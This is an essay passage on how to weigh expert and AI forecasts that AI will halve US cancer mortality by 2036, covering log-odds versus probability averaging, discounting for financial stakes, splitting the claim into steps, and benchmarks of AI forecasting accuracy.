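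The argument for averaging experts' log-odds instead of their probabilities is that log-odds measure the strength of evidence. Moving from 10% to 1% takes about as much evidence as moving from 1% to 0.1%. The two moves are about the same size in log-odds, but in probabilities the second is a tenth the size of the first. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the average of the log-odds is the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of the real experts' evidence.

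It makes sense to average the two groups' evidence, instead of adding it up, because they share some of it. Suppose both groups started from the 10% base rate. The oncologists' evidence then roughly halved the odds, from 1:9 to 1:19, and the AI researchers' evidence multiplied them by 13.5. Applying both changes gives 42%, which would be correct if each group had weighed its evidence properly and the two had learned entirely separate things. But both have read about AlphaFold and know how long trials take. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the more information experts share, the less a forecaster should push their combined forecast towards 0 or 1.

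*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging experts' log-odds. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, which adds up to about 97.5%. Averaging probabilities gives each event a third, which adds up to 100%.

A more serious objection is that log-odds have no limit, so one extreme forecast can dominate the average. If the oncologists said 1% instead of 5%, the foundation's 11% would fall to 5%, and if they said 0.1%, it would fall to 2%. If they said "impossible" and the foundation took that as 0%, the average would be 0% whatever the AI researchers thought. An average of the probabilities would barely change in these cases and would never fall below 15%.

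But a commenter on the post showed that plain averages can also go badly wrong. If nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

How much weight an extreme forecast deserves depends largely on whether it comes from knowledge or carelessness. Another commenter simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same stream of information. Averaging log-odds did better, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had seen more. The replies to Amodei are different, because someone who posts "impossible" within a day or two of a video has probably not worked out whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. The foundation should probably treat such replies as forecasts of a few percent and ask the people who posted them for a number.

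### Discounting for stakes

Ideally the weights would come from track records, but few people have a record on questions like this one, so critics often argue about motives. The financial stakes are large. According to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), the company finished its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, nine days after it released its video for investors, and now faces pressure from shareholders for profits. Semafor reported in August that Anthropic was aiming for up to $200 billion of annual revenue by 2028. Fortune counts Ruth Porat, the president of Google, among the technology leaders who have presented AI as the key to curing cancer. Nearly all of these leaders run companies that sell AI, so their agreement adds little.

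Domain experts also have interests that can bias their forecasts. A cancer researcher who depends on grants has reason to say that laboratories need money more than data centres do, and to tell funders that a breakthrough is near, as campaigners did in 1969. Concern for professional standing mostly encourages caution, because colleagues may ridicule a doctor now for endorsing a prediction of a cure within ten years, but probably will not criticise one in 2036 for having wrongly called it impossible.

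How much to discount an expert's forecast depends on how likely the expert would be to make it if the evidence did not support it. Suppose an executive who is selling shares would have a 90% chance of forecasting a cure if the evidence supported one and a 60% chance if it did not. The forecast is then 1.5 times as likely when the evidence supports a cure, so a listener who had thought there was a 10% chance of such evidence should raise that to only 14%. Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would have a 90% chance of making the same forecast with supporting evidence and a 10% chance without it. That forecast is nine times as likely with the evidence, so the listener should raise the 10% to 50%.

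In both cases the number goes up. A stake can make a statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Critics therefore go too far when they treat the share sale as a reason to think Amodei is wrong, and so do enthusiasts when they dismiss oncologists as people protecting their jobs.

It is more useful to compare what the same people say when the risks of exaggerating differ. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the more cautious wording in Anthropic's prospectus is probably closer to what the company would defend than Amodei's remark in the video.

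People's private behaviour can also be informative. TechSpot mentions a claim by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so confident that AI will cure cancer. If this is true, those researchers sincerely believe the forecast and aren't just making a sales pitch. But sincere people are often wrong, and Sankar's own company sells AI.

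### Splitting the question

The foundation can divide the claim into steps and ask each group about the step on which it gets feedback, instead of choosing one set of weights for the whole question. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Whom to ask | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to produce enough good drug candidates in time | AI researchers and medicinal chemists | 0.8 |
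| Trials of these drugs finish and succeed | Trial statisticians and regulators | 0.3 |
| Enough patients get the drugs for the mortality rate to halve by 2036 | Epidemiologists and health officials | 0.4 |

The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, or about 10%.

The result is close to the 11% from the first set of weights, but it is more informative. Even if the AI researchers persuaded everyone that good candidates were certain, the total would rise only to 12%. With these figures, further argument about how clever AI will become would barely change the total, so the foundation should spend its time on trials. Amodei, who thinks a trial of a very good drug might take a year, would dispute the 0.3. Raising it to 0.7 would bring the total to 22%.

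Asking each group only about its own subject also keeps the foundation from giving weight to an oncologist's guess about AI or an AI researcher's guess about hospitals. But experts don't always get good feedback on forecasts about their own subject. Trial leaders know more than anyone about their own trials and still badly underestimated how long they would take, so the foundation should base its estimates of trial length on past completion times and let the experts adjust them.

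Moderate disagreements about each step can change the product a lot. Someone more hopeful about every step might say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 27%. Someone more doubtful might say 0.6, 0.15 and 0.2, which gives 1.8%. Their results differ fifteenfold, although their estimates for any one step differ by at most 40 percentage points.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead when the steps depend on a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely good at designing drugs. If it does, the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.7, because excellent drugs pass their trials quickly and doctors adopt them quickly. If it doesn't, they are 0.65, 0.05 and 0.1. The average for each step is still the 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 in the table. But the chance that all three steps succeed is 37% in the first case and less than 1% in the second, which averages to 18%, nearly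 twice the 10% from multiplying the table's probabilities.

The mistake in that example is to ask each group separately and ignore the words "assuming that the steps above have succeeded". If the drugs have already won their trials, AI is probably in the good case, so the chance of wide use is about 0.66, not 0.4. Experts find such conditional questions hard and tend to give the same number they would have given without the condition.

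A list of steps can also leave out routes to the same result. Mortality could fall through earlier diagnosis, prevention, or better use of existing drugs. If these had a separate 5% chance of halving the rate, the total probability would rise to 14%. At its current decline of 1.3% a year, the rate will also fall by about 12% in ten years without AI. New drugs would then have to cut only 43% of what is left to halve the original rate.

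Leaving out a necessary step makes the forecast too high. The table, for example, omits the delay between a drug's approval and the deaths it prevents, unless the epidemiologists include it in their 0.4. Splitting a forecast into enough steps can also make it look unlikely, since ten steps at a generous 80% each multiply to 11%. A reasonable precaution is to do the calculation, compare it with a direct forecast of the whole claim, and look for the reason if they are far apart.

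### What the 2026 panel expects AI to do for health

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a version of this split with its expert panel. In June and July 2026 it asked the panel to forecast several measures of health in two scenarios, one in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median answers.

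| Measure | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths worldwide from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

These experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests, but that matters less here, because in this survey they take the rate of AI progress as given and forecast only its effects. They expected the rate of progress to make a difference of more than a million lives a year by 2050. Superforecasters and members of the public expected a smaller difference in the same direction.

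Even so, the forecasts for rapid progress are modest compared with those of the AI companies. The panel's forecast of an 80% fall in deaths over 27 years, from three infections that doctors can already treat or prevent, is about 5.8% a year. US cancer mortality would have to fall faster, by 6.7% a year, to halve by 2036. A life expectancy of 95 would be a gain of 16 years in the 77 years after 2023, compared with the 13 years Americans gained in the 77 years before. Amodei's 2024 essay suggested that powerful AI might allow lifespans to double to about 150 years within a decade or so.

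Many panellists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much in the near term about tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. They reasoned that people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and families are poor, which fits the last row of the foundation's table. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty. This reasoning applies less to cancer in the United States, where the right drug for many cancers doesn't exist yet.

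The panel's forecasts deserve only moderate weight on health. Few of its members get feedback on medical forecasts, and nobody will be able to score these ones for decades. The forecasts are still useful because the panellists accepted the AI optimists' main premise for the sake of argument and did not reach the optimists' conclusion. To persuade them, the optimists would have to explain how capable AI gets treatments to patients so quickly, not just provide more evidence of AI's abilities.

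### Asking AI models for the forecast

The foundation might also ask an AI system, which has no career to protect and can read far more than any panel. Such systems are now very good at forecasting on general questions. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scores AI forecasts on economic data and on questions from prediction markets. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one had for the first time scored better than the superforecasters' median on market questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

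Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from one exercise in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The Institute acknowledges this and planned new human forecasts for the autumn. Good Judgment adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps a lot. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, but both objections are easy to check and seem fair.

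Scientific progress is harder to forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced CUSP, a benchmark of more than 17,000 questions about 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the events came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from prominent AI research. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each on events that happened after its training data ended.

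| Question | Models' results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 44–53% correct | 57% for always answering "no" |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 43–79% correct | 25% for guessing |
| When will it happen? | Typically 4 to 26 months too late | Always naming the average date did better |

The models could often recognise a promising approach but could not tell whether it would succeed. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. It answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely by then, and guessed November 2029. The result appeared in December 2025. The models were also overconfident about whether advances would happen. Letting them search for information published before their training data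 ended improved their answers but did not close the gap.

The late dates that Wu and colleagues interpret as a systematic bias could come largely from the way they chose the events. The dates therefore don't necessarily show that science generally moves faster than forecasters expect. Suppose that 100 advances are equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. A perfect forecaster would predict that each will take about five years. If a benchmark includes only the 20 or so that arrive within two years, all of those predictions will look too late.

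The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because some of the events they describe did not happen. But many of the false events are real findings with a detail changed, so the questions test whether a model can guess the result of a particular experiment. That is not quite the same as judging whether a field will reach a broad goal such as lower mortality.

In one comparison, people and GPT-4o were given the same background information, and people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, the comparison covered only 100 events, all in AI research, and some participants may have partly remembered the results. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and companies have since released much stronger models than any in the study.

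For now, the foundation could reasonably use AI systems to collect base rates, such as how long past cancer trials took and how quickly hospitals adopted successful drugs. It has little reason yet to give much weight to a model's own forecast of whether the mortality rate will halve.
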